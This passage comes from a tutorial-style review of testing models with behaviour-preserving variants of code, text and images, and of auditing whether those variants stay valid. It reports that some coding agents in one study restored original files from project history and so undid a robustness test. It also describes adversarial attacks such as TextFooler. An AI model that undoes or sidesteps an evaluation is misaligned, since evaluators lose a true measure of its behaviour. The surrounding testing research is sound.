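The result is still 30. This step requires `prices` to be a list or something else with numbered positions, and `i` to be a new name. The loop must not reassign `prices` or contain a `continue` statement, because `continue` would skip the line that increases `i` and the loop might never end. The new loop also gives an example of a data dependence. If the tester moved `i = i + 1` above `p = prices[i]`, the function would skip the first price and then raise an error at the end of the list.

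Testers also insert dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used. It must have no side effects, but even code that never runs can change how a function behaves. If `limit` were a global variable instead of an argument, inserting `if False: limit = 0` would make Python treat `limit` as a local variable throughout the function, and the function would raise an error when it tried to read it.

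In a large code base, whether a change is safe can depend on code in another file. The tool built by Mahmud and colleagues rewrites loops by inserting calls to Python's built-in functions `iter` and `next`, so it first checks that the surrounding code has not redefined those names. It swaps the two sides of `a + b` only if it can determine that both are numbers, because joining two strings in the other order gives a different result. If the tool cannot confirm that a condition holds, it leaves the code unchanged.

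They tested these rules but did not prove them. They applied each of their 14 transformations wherever possible in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test outcome changed. That is good evidence, but tests don't cover every behaviour, and some published code transformations have turned out to be wrong.

### How code models have done

Early code models often changed their answers after transformations that preserved a program's behaviour. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of neural network that guess the name of a Java method from its body. One of them, code2vec, correctly named a method `compareTo`, but answered `getCount` after they renamed the variable `other` to `var0`. Across six transformations and three datasets, between 26% and 73% of the outputs changed.

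Those percentages overstate the damage, because the networks had already misnamed most of the methods and many of the changes replaced one wrong name with another. Of the names that were right at first, 23% became wrong for code2vec, 20% for code2seq and under 5% for GGNN. Variable names are also reasonable evidence of what a programmer would have called the method, so some loss of accuracy after renaming variables is not a fault.

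A model can also pass because its input leaves out whatever the transformation changes. *COSET* (Wang and Christodorescu, 2019) compared DyPro, which read records of a program's execution, with three networks that read source code. Renaming and three other ways of tidying code changed between 5% and 23% of the source-code networks' predictions, but none of DyPro's. Renaming a variable does not change the values it takes when the program runs, so DyPro had little chance of failing that test.

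Results for newer models vary widely. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models short Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input. They made one set of variants by renaming variables and another by restructuring the code, for instance by converting loops or inserting dead code. They ran the variants to check that the outputs had not changed. The table gives the accuracy of three models from 2025.

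| Model | Original code | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues left the code alone and changed only the inputs. It fell to 76.2% on the original functions and inputs when they changed only the instructions, telling the model to keep track of types and possible errors. Dependence on variable names and code layout cannot explain these two drops, because the code was unchanged. So the 99% seems to apply only to the published questions in their published form. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, although the experiment does not prove that they were the cause.

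Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, on 54 real bug reports and feature requests. They used all 16 combinations of four models, two agent programs and two benchmarks. Each agent attempted each task 20 times in the original code base and once in each of 20 random variants. The success rate was lower on the variants in 13 of the 16 combinations, but the difference was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it.

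Some of the transformations planted words from the task description in dead code. In one case, an agent searched for one of these words and was misled by the planted copies. Other agents noticed the strange code, looked at the project's history and restored the original files, which undid the test. This happened so often that Mahmud and colleagues limited the amount of planted code.

### Chaining the rules

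A tester can apply several rules in a row. If T₁ preserves the answer for x, and T₂ preserves it for T₁(x), then

g(T₂(T₁(x))) = g(T₁(x)) = g(x),

and the same argument covers any number of steps. A few rules can therefore produce a huge number of variants, some of them very different from the source item. If a program has 20 places where a tester can independently apply a rule or not, there are 2²⁰ versions, or just over a million. Mahmud and colleagues used this argument to prove that every variant from their generator is equivalent to the original, assuming that each single transformation is.

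The conditions for the second rule must hold for T₁(x), not just for x. In the function above, renaming `count` to `i` would have been safe at the start but not after the loop conversion, which introduced another `i`. Similarly, a second new point in a travelling salesman problem must satisfy the detour condition with the first new point included.

Chaining one-sided rules can remove the guarantee that each gives alone. Adding a literal to a clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable, and adding a clause keeps an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable, but a chain that contains both steps guarantees neither answer. Tolerances also add up, so if each step can move the right answer by up to ε, k steps can move it by up to kε.

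Small risks of error also add up. Suppose a code transformation is wrong at one place in 10,000. A variant with 3,000 changed places then has a probability of

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

of containing at least one mistake, if the mistakes are independent. Mahmud and colleagues' variants can have thousands of changed places, which is why their tool skips any place it is unsure about.

### Random variants or the worst variant

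With a million possible variants, the tester has to choose which to run. One option is to draw them at random. If D is the distribution from which the tester draws T, the model's average score estimates

P(f(T(x)) = g(x)), with T drawn from D.

The other option is to search for a variant the model gets wrong. This search estimates how often the model is right about every variant the rules allow.

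Geisler and colleagues did both with NeuroSAT, a network from 2019 that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Their search represents the formula as a table, with a row for each literal and a column for each clause. An entry is 1 if the literal is in the clause and 0 otherwise. The search temporarily allows values between 0 and 1, so it can calculate which small changes would increase the network's error most. It makes those changes, scales them back if they exceed the permitted total, and repeats this up to 500 times. It then uses the values as probabilities to generate 20 actual formulas and keeps the one with the largest error. The rules' conditions restrict the changes, so the right answer is certain throughout.

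The search could change up to 5% of the literals or, for some of the unsatisfiable formulas, add 25% more clauses. NeuroSAT's accuracy was as follows:

| Formulas | 10 to 40 variables | 50 to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Altered at random | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Altered by the search | 50.0% | 39.4% |

Accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, to below 20%. The search had not caused this drop by making the problems harder in general. Geisler and colleagues timed two conventional solvers on 100 formulas before and after the changes. The solvers were faster on the altered unsatisfiable formulas. On the altered satisfiable ones, one solver took about as long as before and the other took somewhat longer, but still only a fraction of a millisecond.

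The search also worked on routing. One network judges whether a short enough trip exists, and adding five points misled it in most of the cases where such a trip did exist. A second network, which proposes a route, produced trips more than 2% longer than the shortest one.

Random sampling can find equally bad variants, but it takes far longer than the search. For satisfiable formulas, matching the search took an average of 1,257 random variants with 1% of the literals changed and 9,532 with 5% changed. The researchers stopped at 20,000 attempts, so the true averages may be higher.

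The random result is the better guide to performance when variation arises by accident, provided that D resembles the variation in the inputs the model will receive. The result can change a lot with D. Mahmud and colleagues drew three transformations for each variant and applied them at 70% of the possible places in each file they selected, and other settings could have given a different average. The search result matters more when somebody might choose inputs to make the model fail, or when even rare failures are unacceptable. Because a search can miss failures, it gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For example, NeuroSAT's accuracy on the worst permitted variants of the smaller formulas is at most about 50%.

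A search like this needs access to the network's internal calculations. If the tester can only send inputs to a model and read its answers, the search has to proceed by trial and error, and when the answers vary from run to run, the model may fail a variant by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every variant, so the transformations have no effect. If it attempts each of 20 variants once, it will fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. Before attributing a failure to the transformation, the tester should run the agent several more times on both the failed variant and the source item.

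## Generating variants of text and images whose preservation must be judged

Nobody can prove that a reworded question still has the same answer, or that a dog is still recognisable in a blurred photograph. A person or a model has to judge such variants, one by one or in a sample. There is more to judge when the method of making them can change anything in the text or image than when it changes one known thing.

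### Six ways to vary a text

| Method | What varies | What is at risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Letters | The result may be another word ("form" for "from") or unreadable | The tester sets the number and kind of errors and can protect chosen words |
| Layout changes | Capitals, spacing, the labels and order of answer options | Meaning that depends on layout, as in a table or the option "both A and B" | Nearly complete, because a short program makes the change |
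| Synonym replacement | Single words | Technical terms, fixed phrases, shades of opinion | The tester can list every replacement, but its effect depends on the sentence |
| Syntactic alternation | Word order and grammatical form | Emphasis, and the reach of words such as "every" and "not" | The tester chooses the construction and the conditions for using it |
| Free paraphrase | Potentially everything | The writer may drop, add or clarify a condition | Only the instructions to the writer |
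| Translation there and back | Words and structure | Distinctions that the other language lacks | The choice of language and translation program |

Even a purely grammatical change can affect the meaning. "Every student read one book" allows a different book for each student, but "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same one. Translating a text into another language and back can also change its meaning. Finnish uses one word for "he" and "she", so a woman in a story may become a man when the story is translated back from Finnish. This doesn't matter if the question is how many apples she bought, but it does if the question is which of two people "she" refers to.

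Typing errors rarely trouble a human reader, but they change a language model's input more than they seem to. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues mention this in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) as a plausible reason why small typing errors lower accuracy.

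### Synonyms and sentence structure compared

In their own experiment, Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of changing words and changing grammar on 23 language models from 2024 and 2025, using three benchmarks. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. They took 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the model has to find each answer in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases, and a language model marks the answers against 1,337 criteria.

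Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, generated the synonym variants by rewriting each item. It was prompted to preserve the meaning and all specialist terms, and to return a list of its replacements with the new text. For SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer unchanged in the passage so that the expected answer would still appear there.

For the structural variants, they ran a parser, which identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence. Rules then determined which of eight changes were possible. For example, an active sentence could become passive only if it had a subject and a direct object, the subject was not "it" and the main verb was not "have". If there were several, the program picked one at random. The same Llama model then rewrote the main clause and left any embedded clauses alone.

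The average losses across the 23 models were as follows:

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points of accuracy | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD, points of word overlap with the right answer | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on particular words than on an abstract grasp of grammar, but one of their examples suggests another explanation. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, which the prompt was supposed to protect. A student who knows Maslow's theory could probably still work out the answer, but would first have to recognise the theory under its new name. The researchers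 do not report having people check the variants, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7 points comes from items like this.

On SQuAD, where the instructions protected the words of the answer, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than changes of structure did. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if damaged terms caused much of the loss on MMLU. The losses on MMLU were also very similar across models. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Items that had become faulty or harder for everybody would produce that pattern.

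The uniform loss left the ranking of models on MMLU almost unchanged. Rankings changed more on the other two benchmarks. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models' scores tended to fall less. The MMLU correlation is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile, because the three smallest models had little room to fall. They scored 13%, 26% and 39% on the original questions, where guessing gets about 25%.

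### New stories around the same numbers

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models more freedom. It started from 100 problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had five models write variants from two prompts. One prompt contained the worked solution and asked for a question that the solution would answer. The other contained the original question and asked for different facts with the same numbers. A problem about a spreading plague could become one about a spreading rumour, so the meaning changed but the calculation and the answer were supposed to stay the same.

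The variants then went through four checks. A rule rejected any variant whose numbers did not match those in the source item. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged whether the old answer looked correct for the new question. Another rule removed variants worded too much like the source item or another variant. Finally, people reviewed the remaining variants and rejected about 4% of them. Of 1,000 variants, 685 passed all four checks.

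The rule about numbers is weak evidence that a variant preserves the problem, because the same numbers can be used differently. "Tom has 5 apples and gives away 2" and "Tom has 2 apples and buys 5" would both pass. Most of the automatic checking therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and a judge that has memorised a famous problem may approve a faulty variant of it. Singh and colleagues found faulty variants for which the tested models still gave the source item's answer. One variant changed the proportion of water in a drink from four-sixths to 60%, which lowered the correct answer from 14 litres to 13.4, but the answer key still had 14.

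The size of the effect depends heavily on how the variants are filtered. Three other models attempted every variant, and the researchers could set a filter to discard some or all of those that all three answered correctly. They then tested 14 models, most of them from 2025. Without the filter, average accuracy was 2.3 points lower on the variants than on the original problems. The gap was 4.0 points at the middle setting and 12.0 points at the strictest.

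The strictest setting keeps only variants that at least one of the three models got wrong, so scores on these would be low even if rewriting had no effect. The unfiltered difference of 2.3 points is the better estimate of the effect of rewriting. Ordinary paraphrases of the same problems lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, after the researchers removed 14 of 500 that changed the problem or its calculation.

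### Why a rewritten item can be easier

One of the original problems asks how much Watson earned in April. Watson works ten hours a day, five days a week, at $10 an hour, and gets a bonus of $300 each week. April is slightly longer than four weeks, but the expected answer counts exactly four:

4 × (10 × 5 × $10 + $300) = $3,200.

One variant states that there are four weeks, which removes the only real difficulty. Singh and colleagues found that models did better on variants like this one. When a model writes a question from a worked solution, it can easily include the solution's hidden assumptions in the question.

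A paraphrase can have the same effect even if the model writing it never sees the solution. Language models tend to use common phrases, so they often turn clumsy or unusual sentences into standard textbook wording. The variant may then resemble the tested model's training data more closely than the source item did. Its answer is still right, but a model that depends on familiar wording may do better on the variant.

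Rewriting can also make an item harder. For example, a shopper with $1,100 spends "all but $11" in one variant and has 1% left in another. The amounts are equal, but the second variant needs an extra step. If a set contains both easier and harder rewrites, their effects partly cancel out in the average, so a small average drop may hide large effects on single items.

Another worry is that a model may find its own style of writing easier to understand. Kostić and colleagues' results show no sign of this. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the 23 models they tested, lost 9.3 points on the MMLU questions it had reworded itself, slightly more than the average.

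### Turning a number in the question into the answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, used a language model mainly for wording and let the structure of the problem supply the new answer. Suppose the source item is:

"Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many are left?"

The answer is 19. Their method hides one of the numbers, say the 6, states the old answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number:

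"Mia buys 4 boxes of pencils and gives away 5 pencils. She has 19 left. How many were in each box?"

The new answer is 6. This is a metamorphic relation in which the right answer changes to a value that the tester already knows.

If the old answer was right and the rewriting is faithful, the hidden number must be a solution to the new problem, but it may not be the only one. Suppose 190 pupils need 5 buses with 40 seats each. If the 190 is hidden, any number of pupils from 161 to 200 is a solution. The remaining text may also reveal the hidden number. Zhao and colleagues describe a seating problem about "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas", where hiding the 3 is pointless because anyone can count the names.

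Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the new problems and checked them. As the checker, it was told to flag any problem whose text leaked the answer or allowed more than one answer, and to solve the rest. A rule then compared its solution with the hidden number, and the program tried again if they differed. Depending on the benchmark, between 93% and 100% of the problems eventually produced an accepted variant.

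The final comparison is exact, but the check still relies on the model to judge whether a problem has only one answer. A match shows that the checker found the expected number, but it could have missed other solutions. The check also rejects valid problems that Gemini cannot solve, so it may remove some of the hardest variants.

Reversal made some problems harder and others easier. On 28 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. On 28 problems from the 2025 competition, Gemma 3 12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4%. The samples are small, but part of the rise may be due to easier guessing, because the solver of a reversed problem has to find a number from the original question, which is often small, while the original answer can be any whole number up to 999.

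Models sometimes gave the old answer to the new problem. They did so in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500, an older benchmark, but in only 0.4% on the 2025 competition problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that memorisation may contribute, but the reversed problem states the old answer as a fact, so a model could also have copied it from the problem text.

### Damaged images

For images, the simplest method is to damage photographs by a fixed procedure. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to build ImageNet-C, on which D'Amour and colleagues later compared their 50 networks. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the collection. Where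 possible, the program also varies the damage within a level, for instance by drawing a new fog pattern for every picture.

Graded severity shows whether a model fails gradually or suddenly, but it does not show when an object has become unrecognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog hides an object's class more often than a change in brightness does. They adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on damage c at severity s, the corruption error is

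CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)].

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate puts easy and hard kinds of damage on a similar scale, but it does not remove invalid variants. Suppose fog makes 20% of the pictures unreadable to anyone, and a model gets only those wrong. If AlexNet's error rate is 80%, the model's corruption error is 20/80 = 25%, although it has made no avoidable mistakes.

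In 2019, tests on the collection showed that networks had become more accurate on clean photographs but still lost about as much accuracy when the photographs were damaged. ResNet-50's error rate on clean photographs was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on damaged photographs, but damage raised the two networks' error rates by about the same amount.

Combining several changes makes it harder to be sure that the object is still recognisable. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) searched for combinations of three colour, contrast and sharpness changes that most reduced a model's accuracy. Some combinations cut a handwritten-digit recogniser's accuracy from 99.3% to about 12%. Volpi and Murino acknowledge that their search did not require the digits to stay legible. They relied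 instead on choosing simple changes and combining only a few.

### New backgrounds and new textures

Cutting an animal out of a photograph and pasting it onto another background leaves traces. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by making two sets of variants from ImageNet photographs, which they sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. In one set, each object got a background from another picture of the same class, and in the other, the background came from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain cutting marks, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them mainly reflects what the background reveals about the class.

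One of the networks tested classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% with a background from the same class and 76.3% with a random one. Of the total drop of 19.9 points, 13.9 appeared before the class of the background changed, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of that change. The remaining gap was 6.0 points for this network and up to 13.6 for others trained on ImageNet.

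In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from categories increasingly distant from the object's own, instead of using only matching or random backgrounds. They measured the distance between two categories by how differently image classifiers represent them. All 35 models they tested became less accurate with distance, losing about 9 to 19 points from the nearest backgrounds to the farthest. The decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position and for visible edges, but it took a different form when they measured distance by the meanings of the category names. A background that is far from the object's category for a classifier may therefore not look especially odd to a person.

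Changes to an object's texture are harder to judge, because texture can be part of what makes an object what it is. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

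The people's answers justify treating "cat" as the right label, at least for the images they could recognise. But the test shows only which cue the network follows when two conflict. A network that gives shape 49% of the weight and texture 51% could choose texture every time, although it uses both almost equally. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues avoided this conflict in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how much performance suffered. They found that these CNNs rely mainly on local shape. A tester who wants to know how much a model needs a cue should therefore suppress it rather than set it against another.

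### Images from generative models

Heavy snow is difficult to add by recipe, because it settles on objects, covers parts of them and changes the light. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion for this. For each category and each kind of change, they trained a small addition to the generator's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the addition, the generator runs with

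θ + sΔ,

where s sets the strength. They kept the generator's random starting point the same and switched the addition on only after the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout was largely settled. The result is a series of similar pictures with more and more snow. The source item is also a generated picture, so a difference between real and generated images can't explain a drop within the series.

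The method covers 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes, including weather and styles such as cartoon and painting. When a change was strong, the generator sometimes failed to preserve the object. Dünkel and colleagues therefore ran four automatic checks, two comparing the picture with a written description and two comparing it with the unaltered picture. They discarded any picture that failed at least two checks.

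When tested against human labels, this filter removed 88% of the invalid pictures and 12% of the valid ones. An earlier method, which only compared the picture with a description, removed 90% of the invalid pictures but also 36% of the valid ones. The valid pictures it discarded were often the hard ones, which made the tested classifier look more robust than it was. In a separate study with human participants, about 1% of the pictures that passed the new filter did not show the right category.

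Dünkel and colleagues then tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the strength of the effect. One standard network, ViT, did better than its rivals on slightly painted images but worse on strongly painted ones. Many classifiers failed suddenly when the cartoon style reached a certain strength. The researchers suggest this may be because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet category. If so, some of these failures are disputable, since a cartoon of a dog could reasonably be labelled as a dog or as a comic book.

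A larger problem is that a generator may change things nobody requested. If its training pictures of snow also contain fir trees and dim light, it may add those along with the snow, and the tester then cannot attribute a failure to the snow alone. Some newer studies control for this much as Xiao and colleagues did. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes running an image editor with no edit requested and marking whatever changed anyway. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes passing unaltered pictures through the same image model as the edited ones, so that both sets share the model's style. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds an automatic check that an edit changed enough inside the intended region and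 little outside it.

### Rules, people or models

Rule-based generators are the best kind for finding out why a model fails. The tester knows exactly what changed, can adjust the size of the change, and can share the program so that others can produce the same kind of variants. But rules cover only a few types of variation, and a rule that ignores context will damage some items.

People are better at keeping several properties fixed at once, as doctoral students did when they edited competition problems for Huang and colleagues. But people can write only a limited number of variants, and a small, fixed set may end up in training data once it is public.

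Models can write natural, varied text in any quantity, and a tester can generate a new set of variants for every evaluation. Models are the right choice when a test needs breadth. But they make mistakes that are easy to miss, and they change an item's difficulty without being prompted to. The same prompt can also give different results after the provider updates the model, so the tester should save the variants as well as the prompt.

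For most text, the best compromise is to have a rule select the change and a model write the sentence, as Kostić and colleagues did for their structural variants. Someone should then read at least a random sample of the results, including variants that the tested models got right, because checking only the failures would miss variants that have become too easy.

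## Checking that the property survived

A tester who skips this check can mistake a fault in the variants for a fault in the model. Let v be the share of variants that are invalid, a the model's accuracy on the valid ones, and b the rate at which its answers to the invalid ones match the old label. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − v)a + vb.

Suppose a model gets 95% of the source items and 95% of the valid variants right. If 30% of the variants are invalid and the model's answers match the old label on 10% of those, its measured accuracy on the variants is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695. The invalid variants alone cause this apparent drop of 25.5 points.

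The false loss equals v(a − b), so measuring a small effect requires a very low share of invalid variants. With the same a and b, the score drops by 2.3 points if just 2.7% of the variants are invalid. That is the whole unfiltered effect that Singh and colleagues measured for rewritten maths problems. A model that overlooks a change in the problem will keep giving the old answer, which counts as correct under a faulty answer key and so raises b. If b is higher than a, invalid variants raise the score.

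Invalid variants are much more common among a model's apparent failures than among variants in general. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants are invalid, with a and b as before. The model "fails" on 45 of the invalid variants and on about 48 of the 950 valid ones, so nearly half of its apparent failures come from invalid variants, though these make up only 5% of the set. An audit of failures will therefore find a much higher share of invalid variants than an audit of a random sample.

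### What audits have found

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications that together used 94 code transformations meant to preserve behaviour. Four of the publications shared working code for several transformations that apply to C or C++, 39 in all. The researchers applied these to functions from open-source projects and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

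One renaming rule did not cover assembly code embedded in a function. Another rule moved a variable's declaration into the first loop that used it, so the variable no longer existed in a second loop that also used it. The original publications used other datasets, which may not have contained such cases.

The figure of 23 out of 39 is the share of transformations rejected, not the share of variants that were invalid. A single bad result was enough to reject a transformation, so some of the rejected ones may work on most functions. But reading 20 results can also miss faults. A transformation that goes wrong one time in ten has a probability of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 of producing 20 good results in a row. With the rejected transformations removed, the remaining 16 still changed 49% of the predictions of two older programs for detecting security flaws.

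For text, most of the evidence comes from attacks on BERT and similar models of that period. An attack is a program that searches for a variant the model gets wrong. TextFooler, from 2019, replaces words with supposed synonyms until the model's answer changes. Morris and colleagues paired its successful variants with the source items and had ten people rate each pair from 1 to 5 for whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". One variant changed the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

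TextFooler accepts a replacement word if its similarity to the original scores at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues used further ratings to find the scores at which people, on average, agreed that the meaning had survived, which were 0.9 for a pair of words and 0.98 for a pair of passages. With both limits in place and a grammar checker added, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets. Lifting only the limit on words brought it back to between 53% and 87%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also exclude some valid variants from the search.

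Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate single replacements instead of whole texts. They took 100 replacements from each of four attacks, and five people rated each one from 1 to 7 after seeing it with a few words of context. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 3% for BAE, an attack that gets its replacement words from BERT itself.

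Successful attacks usually change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted a variant as valid only if every replacement was. If a share q of replacements is valid and the replacements are independent, a variant with i replacements is valid with probability qⁱ. For q = 0.24, that is 24% with one replacement, 6% with two and just over 1% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

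*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports a very different figure for the same attack. People rated the sentiment of altered film reviews, and 93% of TextFooler's successful variants still had their original sentiment. The two studies used different texts and models, but I would not expect that to explain the gap between 4% and 93%. The main difference is the question people were asked, since a review can change in meaning without changing in sentiment.

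*AEON* (2022) reports an audit in which people found that 71% of machine-made test cases had changed in meaning, but only 44% had changed their label. So when sentiment is the target property, a tester should ask about sentiment rather than overall meaning.

The 93% is somewhat too high because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale, where a variant whose sentiment has become unclear is likely to fall. Their results also show that invalid variants are more common among the model's failures. For an attack called Genetic, 86% of the variants that the model misclassified kept their sentiment, compared with 98% of those it classified correctly.

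The largest of these studies is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They recruited 378 people and used successful variants from nine attacks on sentiment models. Each person labelled five variants and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, one at a time and in random order, without seeing the variants' source items at this stage. People chose the expected label for 71.9% of the variants and 88.8% of the unaltered texts. The results for variants ranged by attack from 55.4% for BAE, close to guessing, to 87.5% for IGA. TextFooler's 85.9% was not significantly different from the figure for unaltered texts.

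It would be wrong to conclude that 28% of the variants were invalid, since people also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the unaltered texts. The formula at the start of this section gives a better estimate, with people in place of the model. Assume that people label valid variants as accurately as unaltered texts. If every invalid variant had reversed its sentiment, people would match the old label on 11.2% of them, and

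v = (88.8 − 71.9) / (88.8 − 11.2) ≈ 22%.

If the invalid variants instead became so unclear that people guessed, the 11.2 becomes 50 and v is about 44%. The true value of v is probably between the two estimates.

Variants that nobody selected for fooling a model pass validity checks much more often. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors, stray spaces, paraphrases and other changes to eight benchmarks. A variant counted as valid if the right answer was the same and no necessary information was missing. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and change, and three experts also labelled 35 samples for each of the riskiest combinations. Of the cases judged, 99.8% passed.

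If that figure is right, invalid variants can explain a loss of at most about 0.2 points, because v(a − b) cannot be larger than v. The most harmful word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6.5 points, and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Although people also checked the paraphrases, the audit is less convincing for them because GPT-4o both wrote and judged them. A model that drops a condition while rewriting may well miss the omission when it reads the result.

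### The checks in order

The tester should begin with the checks a computer can do. If the item is a program, the tester can run it and its variant on the same inputs, and any difference in behaviour makes the variant invalid. If a transformation is reversible, the tester can undo it and compare the result with the source item, character by character. For a maths problem with new numbers, a short program can calculate the new answer. These checks are exact but narrow. Running two programs compares them only on the inputs the tester tries, and a successful reversal shows that no information was lost, but a reader may not be able to find that information in the variant.

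The tester then checks edge cases, because a random sample may contain none. To find them, the tester goes through the conditions in the written specification and looks for inputs that might break each one. In code, edge cases include embedded assembly and variables that several loops share. In text, they include negations, quotations and names that are also ordinary words. In maths problems, a sentence added as a distraction may affect the answer.

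*MR-Coupler* (2026), which describes a tool for writing metamorphic tests of Java programs, has a good example of such an audit. Two people with at least four years' experience separately examined one randomly chosen test for each of 100 methods, looking for any valid input that would break the stated relation. They then discussed their disagreements. Eight of the tests were wrong, mainly because of faulty test code or unusual inputs.

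With a sample of 100, eight errors are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Even a sample of 100 with no errors is compatible with a rate of 3%. In general, if n variants contain no errors, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, so a tester who wants to show that fewer than 1% are invalid has to read about 300 and find nothing wrong. The sample size is worth working out before the audit because some of the effects are small.

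People should then answer the variants without seeing the source items, so that they cannot judge a variant by how closely it resembles its source. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made survey form that asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

Readers should see unaltered items mixed in with the variants, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, to show how often people miss the expected answer even when nothing has been changed. No reader should see two members of the same family, and every reader should be able to reply that a question has no answer or more than one. Readers also have to be capable of the task, since someone who can't solve the original competition problem can't validate a variant of it.

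Instructions for raters need a trial run. Hauser and colleagues included word pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "good" and "bad", to catch careless raters. In the first trial, many people agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers added an example and a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fitted the context.

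The next step is to measure how far the readers agree, and the raw percentage can be very misleading when most variants are valid. Suppose two readers each reject 5 of 100 variants, but only one variant is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100. Two readers who each rejected 5% at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

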